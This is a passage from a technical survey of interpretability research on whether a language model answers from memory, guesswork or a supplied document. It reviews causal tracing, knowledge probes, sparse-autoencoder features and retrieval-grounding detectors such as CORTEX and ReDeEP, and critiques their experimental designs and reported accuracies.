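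This result warrants some caution. Noise can't give the model knowledge about the subject, so the "truthful" runs that Yu and colleagues keep are unlikely to be recall. The noise may instead have hidden a misleading cue or shifted the model toward the true answer by chance. For enrichment failures, only 14% of the draws qualified, so the runs kept are an unusual selection. The paper is also inconsistent about which run is the baseline. Changing the baseline would shift every layer's average effect by the same amount, so the location of the peaks is more trustworthy than their height.

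Yu and colleagues then trained the models with an extra objective that raises the true answer's probability in the MLPs' outputs and favours it over the wrong answer in the attention outputs. On paraphrases of questions that Llama-2 had originally got wrong, accuracy reached 47.6%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that the two components are useful places to train, but it is weaker evidence about whether they caused the original errors, for the same reason that ROME's success did not show where GPT-2 XL stored its facts.

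### Tracing a measure of what the model knows

If a model has an internal signal of whether it knows an answer, a researcher could trace that signal along with the answer. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SCIURus* using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. For each training question, they sampled 32 answers from the model and recorded the proportion that were right. They then trained the probe to predict that proportion from the final layer's state at the end of the question, before the model had answered.

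They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For the tracing experiment they turned CounterFact prompts into questions, replaced the subject's embeddings with zeros, and restored clean states one location at a time. Each restored run gave them the probability $m$ of the correct first token and the probe's confidence $p$. They tested whether the two recover together:

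$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} \approx \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A state's normalised effect on the answer should match its normalised effect on the probe. For example, if restoring a state brings back half of the answer's lost probability, it should also bring back half of the probe's lost confidence.

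For most of the questions traced, this simple rule explained more than 60% of the variation between locations. The important states formed the usual two clusters, one in earlier layers at the subject and one in later layers at the last token. Teplica and colleagues also set the outputs of whole attention or MLP layers to zero on other question sets. The resulting changes in accuracy and confidence were related beyond chance in 36 of 38 model-dataset combinations, but more loosely, with a median of 33% of the variation explained. The researchers conclude that the same parts of a model produce the answer and the information about its reliability.

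That conclusion is plausible, but the design makes some agreement likely. The probe reads the final layer's state at the last position, and the model computes its answer from that same state, so damage to the state will tend to affect both the probe's output and the answer. The statistical test checks only whether the match is better than it would be with shuffled locations, which Teplica and colleagues themselves call a somewhat weak criterion.

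The exceptions matter more for detecting guesses. When the model was asked who owns Google Street View, restoring only the token "Google" made the correct answer less probable than in the corrupted run, yet the probe became more confident. The researchers suspect that some components prevent the model from copying words out of the question. When asked which instrument Terence Blanchard plays, the model was confidently wrong, and the probe's confidence may have followed the path to the wrong answer. The main analysis leaves out such cases because it includes only questions where the correct answer's first token had a probability above 5% in the clean run. So the experiment shows that confidence and accuracy share a path when the model has a reasonable chance of being right, but it can't show that a trace would expose a confident error.

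### Features for known and unknown names

The methods so far infer whether a model knows a subject from how it produces an answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal state that indicates this directly. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, is active for only some inputs, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

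"Do I Know This Entity?" tested Gemma 2 models on attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The study then scored each feature by the difference between how often it was active at the last token of known names and of unknown names. The best features separated known from unknown entities across all four types and were in the middle layers, with scores peaking around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model. The top "known" feature is active for "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the top "unknown" feature for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

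These features also affect behaviour. With the "unknown" feature turned up, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. When Ferrando and colleagues removed the "unknown" direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. With the "known" feature turned up, the model made up details about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions also had to be strong, about twice the size of the hidden state, so the model may rely less on these features in normal use than the experiments suggest.

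The experiments also found that the later attention heads that extract a subject's attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. The "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names. This could explain a weak causal path from an unfamiliar subject, since heads that attend little to a name will extract little from it.

These features have clear advantages over a trace for deciding whether a model knows a subject. The researcher needs only one ordinary run and does not have to choose a type of noise, a window of layers or a wrong answer for comparison. The features also concern the subject itself, whereas a trace measures how much one route contributed to a particular word. If the model recalls a fact through early attention instead of the MLPs, the trace may be weak even though the features still mark the name as known.

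But a model can recognise a subject without recalling the requested fact. In the chat format of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features that favour declining to answer appear to be active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Its features for familiar names were only weakly active, but that was enough to make it answer, and strongly suppressing them eventually made it decline.

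Ferrando and colleagues therefore ran a separate search for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, excluding questions the model refused. They looked at the tokens between the end of the question and the start of the answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, the best feature was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or undetermined things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its AUROC was 73.2%, meaning that a random wrong answer scored as more doubtful than a random right one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. That is useful, but many confident errors would still go undetected. Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly indicate whether a model is recalling something, so errors from strong false associations look much like correct answers.

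### Reading a weak path at the subject

A weak path at the subject raises the probability that the model guessed or used a shortcut, provided the researcher has checked the settings and knows where the model normally carries facts. The size of the increase depends on how common guessing is. Suppose a model recalls 80% of its answers, and a classifier has the GPT-2 XL error rates above. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 224 that the model recalled and about 183 that it did not, so more than half of the flagged answers would be recalled facts.

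Identifying an answer as a guess doesn't show whether it is false. In PRISM, one of GPT-2 XL's guesses is that Haydn Bendall comes from "England", which is less specific than the reference answer, Essex, but compatible with it. Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 CounterFact answers as possible heuristics, and all of them match the dataset's correct answers because the study examined only prompts that the model had completed correctly. The enrichment failures that Yu and colleagues traced all produced wrong answers, even though their strongest effects were at the subject. Without a source text, the strength of the causal path is evidence about how the model reached its answer, but checking whether the answer is right, such as "Singapore" for Thomas Ong, still requires looking it up.

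## Answering from a source text: telling use of the text from use of memory

A reader can check whether a source text in the prompt supports the model's answer, but can't tell from that whether the model answered from the text or from memory. Monea and colleagues adapted causal tracing to distinguish the two, using texts that contradict the model's memory.

### Paragraphs that contradict memory

They built Fakepedia in four steps:

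1. They started with 27,610 facts from ParaRel and kept the 5,327 for which GPT-2 XL ranked the true object as the most probable next token.
2. For each fact they drew false objects of the same type as the true one, such as another company for a company, and kept the four that GPT-2 XL found least probable.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a paragraph asserting each false fact.
4. Automatic filters removed faulty paragraphs, such as those that never mentioned the false object. This left 6,090.

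Three annotators then read a sample of 100 paragraphs and judged that 97% asserted the false fact without supporting the true one, compared with 79% before filtering.

Improbable objects make a grounded answer easy to recognise. GPT-2 XL is unlikely to name Nintendo as the developer of iOS 8 from a vague memory, so if it gives that answer when given the paragraph, it almost certainly used the paragraph. "Apple" is harder to interpret because the paragraph describes iOS 8 as Nintendo's operating system but also mentions a "partnership between Nintendo and Apple". A model could copy "Apple" from the text rather than recall it, even though the text doesn't support it as the answer.

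How often models follow such a text depends heavily on the model and the prompt. When Monea and colleagues asked models to choose between the false and the true object in a multiple-choice question, Mistral 7B chose the false one 90% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 1%. Telling the models to rely only on the text raised these figures to 92% and 28%.

Newer models can be much more likely to follow a source text. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single sentence with a false answer before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In another test, telling five models to use their own knowledge reduced the rate to between 6% and 71%. Some of the questions were about obscure films, which a model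 may have remembered little about, but most of the models also followed the sentence on popular subjects. So GPT-4 Turbo's 1% can't be used to estimate how often current models ignore a document.

### Masking the subject and restoring whole columns

Monea and colleagues found that ordinary traces changed a good deal with the type and size of the noise. They therefore developed Masked Grouped Causal Tracing, which masks the subject's tokens and restores states in groups:

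1. In the clean run, give the model the paragraph followed by an incomplete statement about the subject. Record the answer $o$, its probability and all the internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, replace each token of the subject with an end-of-text token, and record the new probability of $o$.
3. In the restored run, keep the masked subject but put back the clean states of one token at every layer together. Do this separately for the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the hidden states.
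4. Calculate the normalised effect.
5. Repeat for the other tokens, and average the results within six groups: the first, middle and last subject tokens, and the first, middle and last tokens after the subject.

For the MLP outputs $m_i^{(1)}, \dots, m_i^{(L)}$ of token $i$ in a model with $L$ layers, the normalised effect is

$$\frac{\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } m_i^{(1)},\dots,m_i^{(L)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]}{\mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]}$$

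The answer $o$ is whatever the model produced in the clean run, so the researchers trace "Nintendo" when the model followed the paragraph and "Apple" when it did not. The method therefore doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance.

Restoring all layers together divides the number of restored runs by the number of layers in the model, which is 48 for GPT-2 XL and 32 for Llama 2 7B. However, the researcher then learns only which token matters, not at which layer.

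### A strong effect in the ungrounded answers

Monea and colleagues traced GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B on Fakepedia. They let the models complete the statement freely instead of choosing between two options, and counted an answer as grounded if it matched the paragraph's false object. GPT-2 XL gave grounded answers for 36.8% of the paragraphs and Llama 2 7B for 58.9%.

The MLPs at the last subject token had a large effect on ungrounded answers, but no single site stood out for grounded ones. The researchers conclude that grounding is a more distributed process than recall. A strong path through the subject's MLPs was therefore a sign of an ungrounded answer, while a weak one was typical when the model had followed its text. The results were similar for paragraphs that only imply the false fact, as in the Yahoo and iPod Nano example.

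The pattern does not hold for every model. In early experiments with the first LLaMA model, the effects were spread over more tokens whether or not the answer was grounded.

The trace may also not measure the path from the source text. Its six groups cover only the subject and the tokens after it, which suggests that the researchers masked the name where it appears in the final statement, although they do not state this. If so, the paragraph comes before the masked name, and its states are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring them could not change anything. The experiment would then measure only the memory path in the presence of a text.

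That would also make the lack of a clear site for grounded answers less surprising. After a paragraph that keeps mentioning Nintendo, a model may complete "is a product of" with "Nintendo" even when the subject is masked. Masking would then barely lower the answer's probability, so restoring a state could recover little. A researcher would have to corrupt or block the paragraph's own tokens to test the source-path hypothesis directly.

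### Detecting ungrounded answers

Monea and colleagues then tested whether these traces could identify ungrounded answers automatically. They took 4,000 answers from GPT-2 XL, half of them grounded, and used 80% to train a classifier built from many small decision trees. For each answer, the classifier received 18 numbers, which measured the effects of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and hidden states in each of the six token groups. They chose GPT-2 XL because its traces differed least between the two kinds of answer, which should make its answers the hardest to classify.

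The classifier labeled 92.8% of the 800 test answers correctly and got about 58 wrong. The most important feature was the MLP effect at the last subject token, which accounted for 23.4% of the total importance, almost twice as much as the next feature.

A classifier given only the answer's probabilities in the clean and corrupted runs reached 76.3%. Chance is 50%, so more than half of the improvement over chance requires no restored runs. The restored runs still add 16.5 percentage points, which is good evidence that the internal pattern contains information the two probabilities do not.

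Some of the accuracy may come from overlap between the training and test data, as with the classifier that Saynova and colleagues trained. Each fact can appear in Fakepedia with up to four false objects, and Monea and colleagues do not report keeping all the paragraphs about one fact together in either the training set or the test set. Half of the test answers were ungrounded, so where ungrounded answers are rarer, a smaller share of the flagged answers would be ungrounded.

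The researchers acknowledge several limits. The rate of grounding may depend on how they worded the prompt. The object has to be the last token of the statement, which rules out most long answers, and the classifier may work less well on data that don't fit this format. They also did not separate absurd false facts from plausible ones, which matters because Abbas and colleagues found that models repeated their original answer more often when the edited date was further from the truth.

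Another limit is that every paragraph contradicts a fact that GPT-2 XL can recall, whereas documents in ordinary use are mostly accurate. With an accurate page about iOS 8, the MLPs at the subject tokens may supply "Apple" while attention copies the same word from the page. The classifier's training data included no such cases, and its accuracy on them is unknown.

### Attention heads that favour the text or the memory

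Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for the competition between text and memory in individual attention heads. They gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They paired 248 countries and territories with every wrong capital, which made 62,992 prompts.

Models answered from memory more often when the country was common in the training data. For each head they calculated how far its output pushed the model towards one answer or the other:

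$$\Delta_h = (r_h W_h) \cdot (u_{\text{text}} - u_{\text{memory}})$$

Here $r_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $W_h$ is the part of the attention layer's output matrix for that head. The model uses the vectors $u_{\text{text}}$ and $u_{\text{memory}}$ to compute the logits of "London" and "Warsaw", respectively. A positive $\Delta_h$ means the head favours the text.

Researchers chose one "memory head" and one "in-context head" from the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B and multiplied the value vectors of each by a constant. Multiplying the memory head's value vectors by −0.7 raised the share of answers from the text from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share from memory from 43% to 4%. Shifting answers toward memory was much harder, and strengthening the memory head raised the share of remembered answers only to 50%.

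A negative multiplier reverses what the head contributes, so this experiment shows that the head can control the answer without measuring how much the model normally depends on it. The head is also specialized, since its weights mainly promote geographical words and the same intervention failed on CounterFact, where it made both answers from the text and answers from memory less common.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts in prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the false word a higher probability than the true one in 96% of 10,000 prompts. In the early layers, the signal for "Apple" was strongest at the subject, and the signal for "Google" was strongest at the word "Google" itself. Attention then wrote most of both signals to the last position.

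The most active heads all attended to "Google", including those that favoured "Apple". The heads favouring "Apple" worked mainly by lowering the logit of "Google", and did little to raise that of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues increased a few of these heads' attention to "Google", the share of true answers rose to about 50%.

The source-path hypothesis needs to account for the direction of a causal effect as well as its size. An attention head that reads a word in the text and lowers that word's probability forms a strong causal path from the text, but the path works against the answer the text supports. A researcher who measured only the size of the effect could mistake it for evidence that the model had used the text.

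Such heads may also help explain why Monea and colleagues found no dominant site for grounded answers. They restored a token's attention outputs as a whole, which combines heads that promote the text's answer with heads that suppress it. These opposing effects can partly cancel, so individual heads could still have strong effects even without a dominant site.

### What the reproductions changed

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B and confirmed the main result. Multiplying the attention to the false word by 5 in the selected GPT-2 heads raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers mostly left the false answer in place.

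Campregher and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress copying in general, whether the copied word is true or false. To test this, they put the true statement first, so that the model only had to repeat it. If the heads suppressed only false words, strengthening them should have done little harm. But GPT-2's rate of true answers fell below 90% with a multiplier of 5. With a multiplier of 10, the rate fell below 70% for both GPT-2 and Pythia, and Pythia's other answers were mostly words like "the" and "also".

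Many of the answers that seemed to come from memory could also have come from the subject's name. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the name contains the true answer, as in "Apple A5 is created by". The table shows GPT-2's answers when the researchers multiplied the attention by 10.

| Prompts for GPT-2 small | Number of prompts | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| The subject's name contains the answer | 6,229 | 71% |
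| The subject's name does not contain the answer | 3,771 | 23% |

On prompts without this hint, 45% of the answers were neither the true word nor the false one. So weakening the copying from the text often let GPT-2 copy from the name instead, and when the name gave it nothing to copy, it often failed to recall the fact. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. On prompts without them, the intervention raised its share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

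The wording also affects how often GPT-2 gives the true answer. It did so 412 times when the two sentences had the same form, and 2,186 times, without any intervention, when the first sentence instead began with "Consider" and the subject's name and continued with "It". Repeating a sentence almost word for word encourages the model to copy, and ordinary documents rarely contain such repetition before a question.

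A second reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-2 small had the true word as its top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 base prompts, although Ortu and colleagues had described all of them as facts the model completes correctly. For Pythia-6.9B the number was 9,137. For the other 4,821 prompts given to GPT-2 small, there may have been no stored fact for the text to compete with.

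After Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts properly, most of the main findings held in both models, but they say the Pythia results do not support the claim that the subject's position holds the true fact. In Llama 3.1 8B the heads were much less specialised. One head strongly favoured the text's answer, while the contributions to the true answer were spread over several. The two reproductions come from the same university and share an author, so they are not fully independent, but their criticisms concern different weaknesses.

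Both also found that the results depend on the subject matter. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head in layer 24 that favours the text when the answer is a place and memory when the answer is a language. Its average effect across the dataset is close to zero, so a researcher who picked heads by their averages would leave it out, even though it has a considerable effect on individual answers.

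### Training a model to follow its text

If a model already has components that favour the text, training could improve grounding by strengthening them or by building something new. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) tested which happens in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and made some comparisons on larger models and other model families.

The model was trained in nine ways. Five used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers and rewards the better ones. Three used supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The last used DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected; here the grounded answer was the preferred one.

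Grounding was measured on the 1,089 CounterFact items that the model answered correctly from memory. Each prompt included a statement contradicting the remembered answer, and the score was the share of answers that followed the statement, out of those that followed either the statement or memory. The starting model scored 55.8%. DPO raised this to 64.6%, fine-tuning on examples with conflicts to 62.0%, and fine-tuning without conflicts to 58.3%. The GRPO versions scored between 56.3% and 59.5%. On questions like those used for DPO, the gain was far larger, from 58.6% to 96.4%.

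Before any of this training, Gupta and Gupta had looked for a direction in the starting model's hidden states that separates grounded answers from remembered ones. They averaged the last position's state in layer 21 of 28 over the items where the model followed the text, and subtracted the average over the items where it followed memory:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{text}} - \bar{h}_{\text{memory}}$$

They then added a multiple of this direction to the hidden state, or subtracted one, while the model generated its answer. As a control, they did the same with random directions of equal length. The table shows the share of questions on which the model gave only the text's answer. In each case the direction comes from the starting model of that family and size.

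| Model | Intervention | Grounding direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, starting model | Add | 56.9% | 46.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B after DPO | Subtract | 42.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B after fine-tuning on conflicts | Subtract | 26.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3B after DPO | Subtract | 49.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen 7B, starting model | Add | 43.4% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 7B after DPO | Subtract | 52.6% | 70.1% |
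| Llama 3.2 3B after DPO, layer 15 | Subtract | 59.5% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B after DPO, layer 21 | Subtract | 78.0% | 79.8% |

Subtracting a direction that existed before training thus removed much of what training had added. In Llama, the effect depended heavily on the layer, since the same kind of intervention worked in layer 15 but had almost no effect in layer 21. Someone who tested only layer 21 might have concluded that the model has no such direction.

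Adding the direction to the untrained 1.5B model also reproduced part of the gain. The share of grounded answers rose from 46.7% to 56.9%, closing 35% of the gap to the DPO model's 75.9% on the same 137 questions. At this strength, the model's recall without a text hardly changed. This suggests that the direction affects which source the model uses without removing the stored facts, so a model can answer from the text even when it can still recall the fact that the text contradicts.

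The results for heads are similar. Gupta and Gupta disabled each head in turn to find the eight that mattered most when text and memory conflicted. In the trained 1.5B models they examined, seven or eight of these were the same as in the starting model. None of the eight was among the top eight for a matched task that required only recall. Disabling these eight reduced the relevant logit difference by 6.76 on the conflict task and by 0.35 on the recall task.

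This is fairly strong evidence that training mostly reused what was already there, but it has limits. The subtractions in the 1.5B models were about half as long as a typical hidden state and made the answers less decisive. After the subtraction from the DPO model, 41% of the answers did not clearly favour either source, compared with 27% for the random direction. The researchers counted an answer as grounded if it contained the right words, which agreed only moderately with another language model's judgments. They also found a second direction, linked to the presence of a text, that could change grounding largely independently of the first, so a stable direction doesn't rule out new computation elsewhere.

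The direction was less useful for individual answers. Gupta and Gupta tried to predict which answers DPO would switch from memory to the text, using how far the starting model's state already pointed along the direction. This gave an AUROC of 63.6%, where chance is 50%. The difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, which requires no access to internal states, gave 71.8%, and adding the direction to it barely changed the result.

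## Checking long answers against retrieved documents

A retrieval system may put fifteen documents into a prompt and get back a thousand-token report that the documents only partly support. Meng and colleagues designed causal tracing for a single answer token after a short prompt about one subject, and it doesn't transfer easily to such a report.

### What a full trace would cost

A trace of "The Space Needle is in downtown" corrupts one name and measures the probability of one word. A report mentions dozens of people, places and quantities, so the researcher has to pick a subject for every claim, and some claims have no obvious subject. Each claim also spans several tokens, each with its own probability.

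Later parts of a report depend on earlier parts too. Suppose a report gives the dose of a drug as 100 mg and repeats the figure two paragraphs later. The model may have read the first "100" in a document and copied the second from its own text. If the researcher corrupts the documents but keeps the report's wording, the second "100" will have a weak path from the documents, even though the figure came from them. The researcher could instead let the model rewrite the report after each corruption, but the new report may be worded differently and have no matching token to compare.

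Activation patching can also require many runs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives its complexity as O(nk), so it grows with the number of examples times the number of components. The reports studied in *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) are a realistic size. The 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B wrote them from up to 15 documents, and they averaged about 1,091 tokens. The table assumes 500 tokens per document, ten draws of noise and one second per run.

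| What the researcher restores | Calculation | Restored runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each document token at each layer | 7,500 × 32 × 10 | 2,400,000 | 28 days |
| Each document token, all layers together | 7,500 × 10 | 75,000 | 21 hours |
| Each token of forty ten-token claims, at each layer | 400 × 32 × 10 | 128,000 | 36 hours |
| One whole document at a time | 15 × 10 | 150 | 2.5 minutes |

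A single run over a fixed text gives the probability of every token in it. If each answer token needed its own runs, these figures would be far higher. The second row is for layers grouped as in Masked Grouped Causal Tracing. The third is for a memory trace, in which the researcher corrupts the subject of each claim separately.

The method in the last row is practical to run and does test causation, but it shows only which document matters. Like tracing single components, it can also miss documents that the model needs together.

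### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with calculus. The researcher runs the model on the clean and corrupted inputs, then uses a backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, to find how sensitive the output is to every activation at once. The estimated effect of replacing activation $a_i$ with $a'_i$ is

$$(a'_i - a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

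where $M$ is the measured output, such as a token's log-probability. As *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) notes, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. A long answer needs more, because each token's probability is a separate $M$. For the example report, that means about 1,091 backward passes, or one per sentence if the researcher adds up the log-probabilities.

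The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a token has a probability of 99.9% and a patch lowers its logit by 10. Near 99.9%, small changes in the logit hardly affect the probability, so the gradient predicts a drop of about 1 percentage point. The actual drop is about 96 points, to 4.3%, so the estimate would make a strong path look very weak.

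Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways attribution patching can miss important components, and proposed corrections for both. The size of the error also depends on the model and the task. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts large errors for Pythia-410M on sentences like the one about John and Mary, small errors for GPT-2 on the same task, and intermediate errors for Gemma 2 2B on factual prompts. Researchers had suspected that layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state, contributed to the error, but removing it from GPT-2 small did not make the estimates more accurate.

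Some improved versions of attribution patching use more computation. One, described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the test error in GPT-2, which suggests that a researcher could measure a few components exactly and estimate the rest. A researcher can check any important estimate of a causal effect with a real patch. A near-zero estimate needs this check before anyone calls the path weak.

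### Removing the documents and comparing states

The simplest intervention on the source path is to remove all the documents. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, compare a model's internal states with and without them, and use the differences to detect unsupported tokens:

1. Give an open model the question, the documents and the finished answer. Record the final layer's state at each answer token.
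2. Repeat this without the documents, keeping the answer the same.
3. Subtract the second state from the first to get the change at each token, $\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{ref}} - h_i^{\text{no-ref}}$.
4. Subtract the changes at earlier answer tokens, weighted by how much attention token $i$ pays to them.
5. Give both results to a small neural network trained on tokens that annotators have labelled as supported or unsupported.
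6. Smooth the scores, so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label.

Step 4 addresses the problem of the repeated "100 mg". With attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, it computes

$$c_i = \Delta h_i - \sum_{j<i}\alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j$$

The second "100" may change little when the documents are removed, because the first one is still in the model's context. The sum reflects the token's dependence on earlier text that the documents did affect, so the classifier can use it to recognise the token as supported.

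Furumai and colleagues tested the method with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their first benchmark was the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where human annotators marked the unsupported passages in 5,934 answers. The second, HalluRAG, has 2,243 answers and includes cases with irrelevant documents. Because GPT-4o labelled whole sentences in HalluRAG, the researchers treated every token in a flagged sentence as unsupported.

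The table shows average precision (maximum 1), which summarises the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported as the detector catches more of the unsupported tokens. The comparison methods classify states from a single run with the documents present, and the table shows whichever of the two strongest scored higher.

| Benchmark and analysing model | CORTEX, no smoothing | Best comparison, no smoothing | CORTEX, smoothed | Best comparison, smoothed |
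|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama | 0.518 | 0.427 | 0.569 | 0.519 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen | 0.534 | 0.458 | 0.594 | 0.508 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral | 0.486 | 0.424 | 0.547 | 0.526 |
| HalluRAG, Llama | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.769 | 0.753 |
| HalluRAG, Qwen | 0.725 | 0.658 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.730 | 0.742 |

The paper's main results compare smoothed CORTEX scores with unsmoothed scores from the other methods, and CORTEX leads by 12 to 14 points on RAGTruth. When every method gets the same smoothing, its lead there shrinks to between 2 and 9 points, and it falls slightly behind on HalluRAG with two of the three models.

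Comparing runs with and without documents also helps less than expected from the design. With Qwen on RAGTruth, $\Delta h_i$ alone scored 0.473, barely above the 0.458 of the best single-run method. Subtracting the earlier tokens' changes raised the score to 0.534, and smoothing raised it to 0.594. When the researchers judged whole answers by the highest token score, CORTEX did about as well as the better comparison methods.

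Removing the documents is a true intervention, and $\Delta h_i$ is its effect on a state. But adding any long text changes the states that follow it, so the effect is not specific to the passage that supports a claim. Irrelevant documents of the same length would be a better control than no documents. The classifier then learns which changes tend to accompany the annotators' labels of support, but nobody tests whether those changes made the token more probable.

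It also measures that effect in the wrong model for studying grounding, because it doesn't use the model that wrote the answer. Furumai and colleagues treat every answer as coming from a model they can't inspect, so they analyse it with another. They state that their detector checks whether the documents support an answer, not whether it is true. In one of their examples, the detector flags an answer for adding sensible advice that the documents don't contain.

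### Scoring the use of documents and memory

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2025) uses the internal states of Llama models to score each of the two paths an answer might take, without removing anything from the input.

The external context score measures the use of documents. For each attention head $h$ in layer $l$, they take the 10% of document tokens that get the most attention from the current token $n$. They average the final-layer states of those tokens and compare the result with the current token's own final state:

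$$E_n^{l,h} = \cos\left(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j\in I} x_j^{L},\; x_n^{L}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the set of selected tokens, $L$ is the last layer, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A high score means the head attends to text that resembles what the model is writing.

The parametric knowledge score measures the use of memory. The researchers decode the hidden state into probabilities for the whole vocabulary just before and just after an MLP, and calculate the difference between the two distributions:

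$$P_n^{l} = \text{JSD}\left(q(x_n^{\text{mid},l})\,\|\,q(x_n^{l})\right)$$

The function $q$ does the decoding, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the distributions are identical. A high score means that the MLP changed the words the model seemed about to produce. That change may not come from a stored fact, because an MLP may also be processing what attention has just read.

On RAGTruth, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B had higher context scores for supported answers than for unsupported ones. MLPs in the later layers had higher memory scores for unsupported answers. The detector adds up the memory scores of selected MLPs and subtracts the context scores of selected heads, with weights chosen on validation data.

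These are correlations, so Sun and colleagues ran interventions to support a causal reading. They took the 32 heads that seemed most involved in copying and replaced their attention scores with random numbers. Separately, they took the five MLPs most associated with unsupported answers and multiplied their output by ten. Each change lowered the probability of supported answers more than the same change to nearby heads or MLPs did.

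So these components can affect whether the model gives a supported answer. But the researchers ran this experiment only on supported answers, and damaging those doesn't show what causes unsupported answers. A tenfold increase is also far larger than anything that would happen in normal use.

They have some evidence in the other direction. Removing a single MLP from Llama 2 7B usually reduced a measure of the model's bias towards memory. On questions from SQuAD, the bias fell from 5.1% to 1.2% without the last layer's MLP and to 2.2% without layer 16's. They also strengthened the copying heads and weakened the selected MLPs whenever the detector's score for a token was high. GPT-4o judged the changed answers more truthful in 155 of 450 RAGTruth comparisons for Llama 2 7B, judged the originals more truthful in 110 and called the rest ties. This test is the most relevant because it tries to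 prevent errors, but it changed the heads and MLPs together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

For detection, the context score does most of the work. The table gives the AUROC on RAGTruth for the version that scores each token.

| Model | Memory score only | Context score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

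A second version, which works on larger chunks of text, scored 0.746 on RAGTruth with Llama 2 7B and 0.824 with the 13B model, slightly above the best competing methods' 0.729 and 0.809. The improvement was larger on another dataset, Dolly (AC), where with the 7B model it scored 0.795 against 0.711. Speed is a clearer advantage. The two versions took 0.20 and 0.12 seconds per query on the 7B model, while a checker that sends each claim to an outside model took 8.79 seconds.

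Sun and colleagues also examined what the heads attended to when Llama 2 7B made an error. In 65.2% of the cases they tested, the most-attended passage contained relevant information from a correct answer, according to GPT-4o. In those cases, the model apparently attended to the right passage but failed to use the information. Attention to a passage is therefore poor evidence that the passage caused the answer, which is a good reason not to use attention weights to measure the source path.

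### Is strong MLP activity a warning sign?

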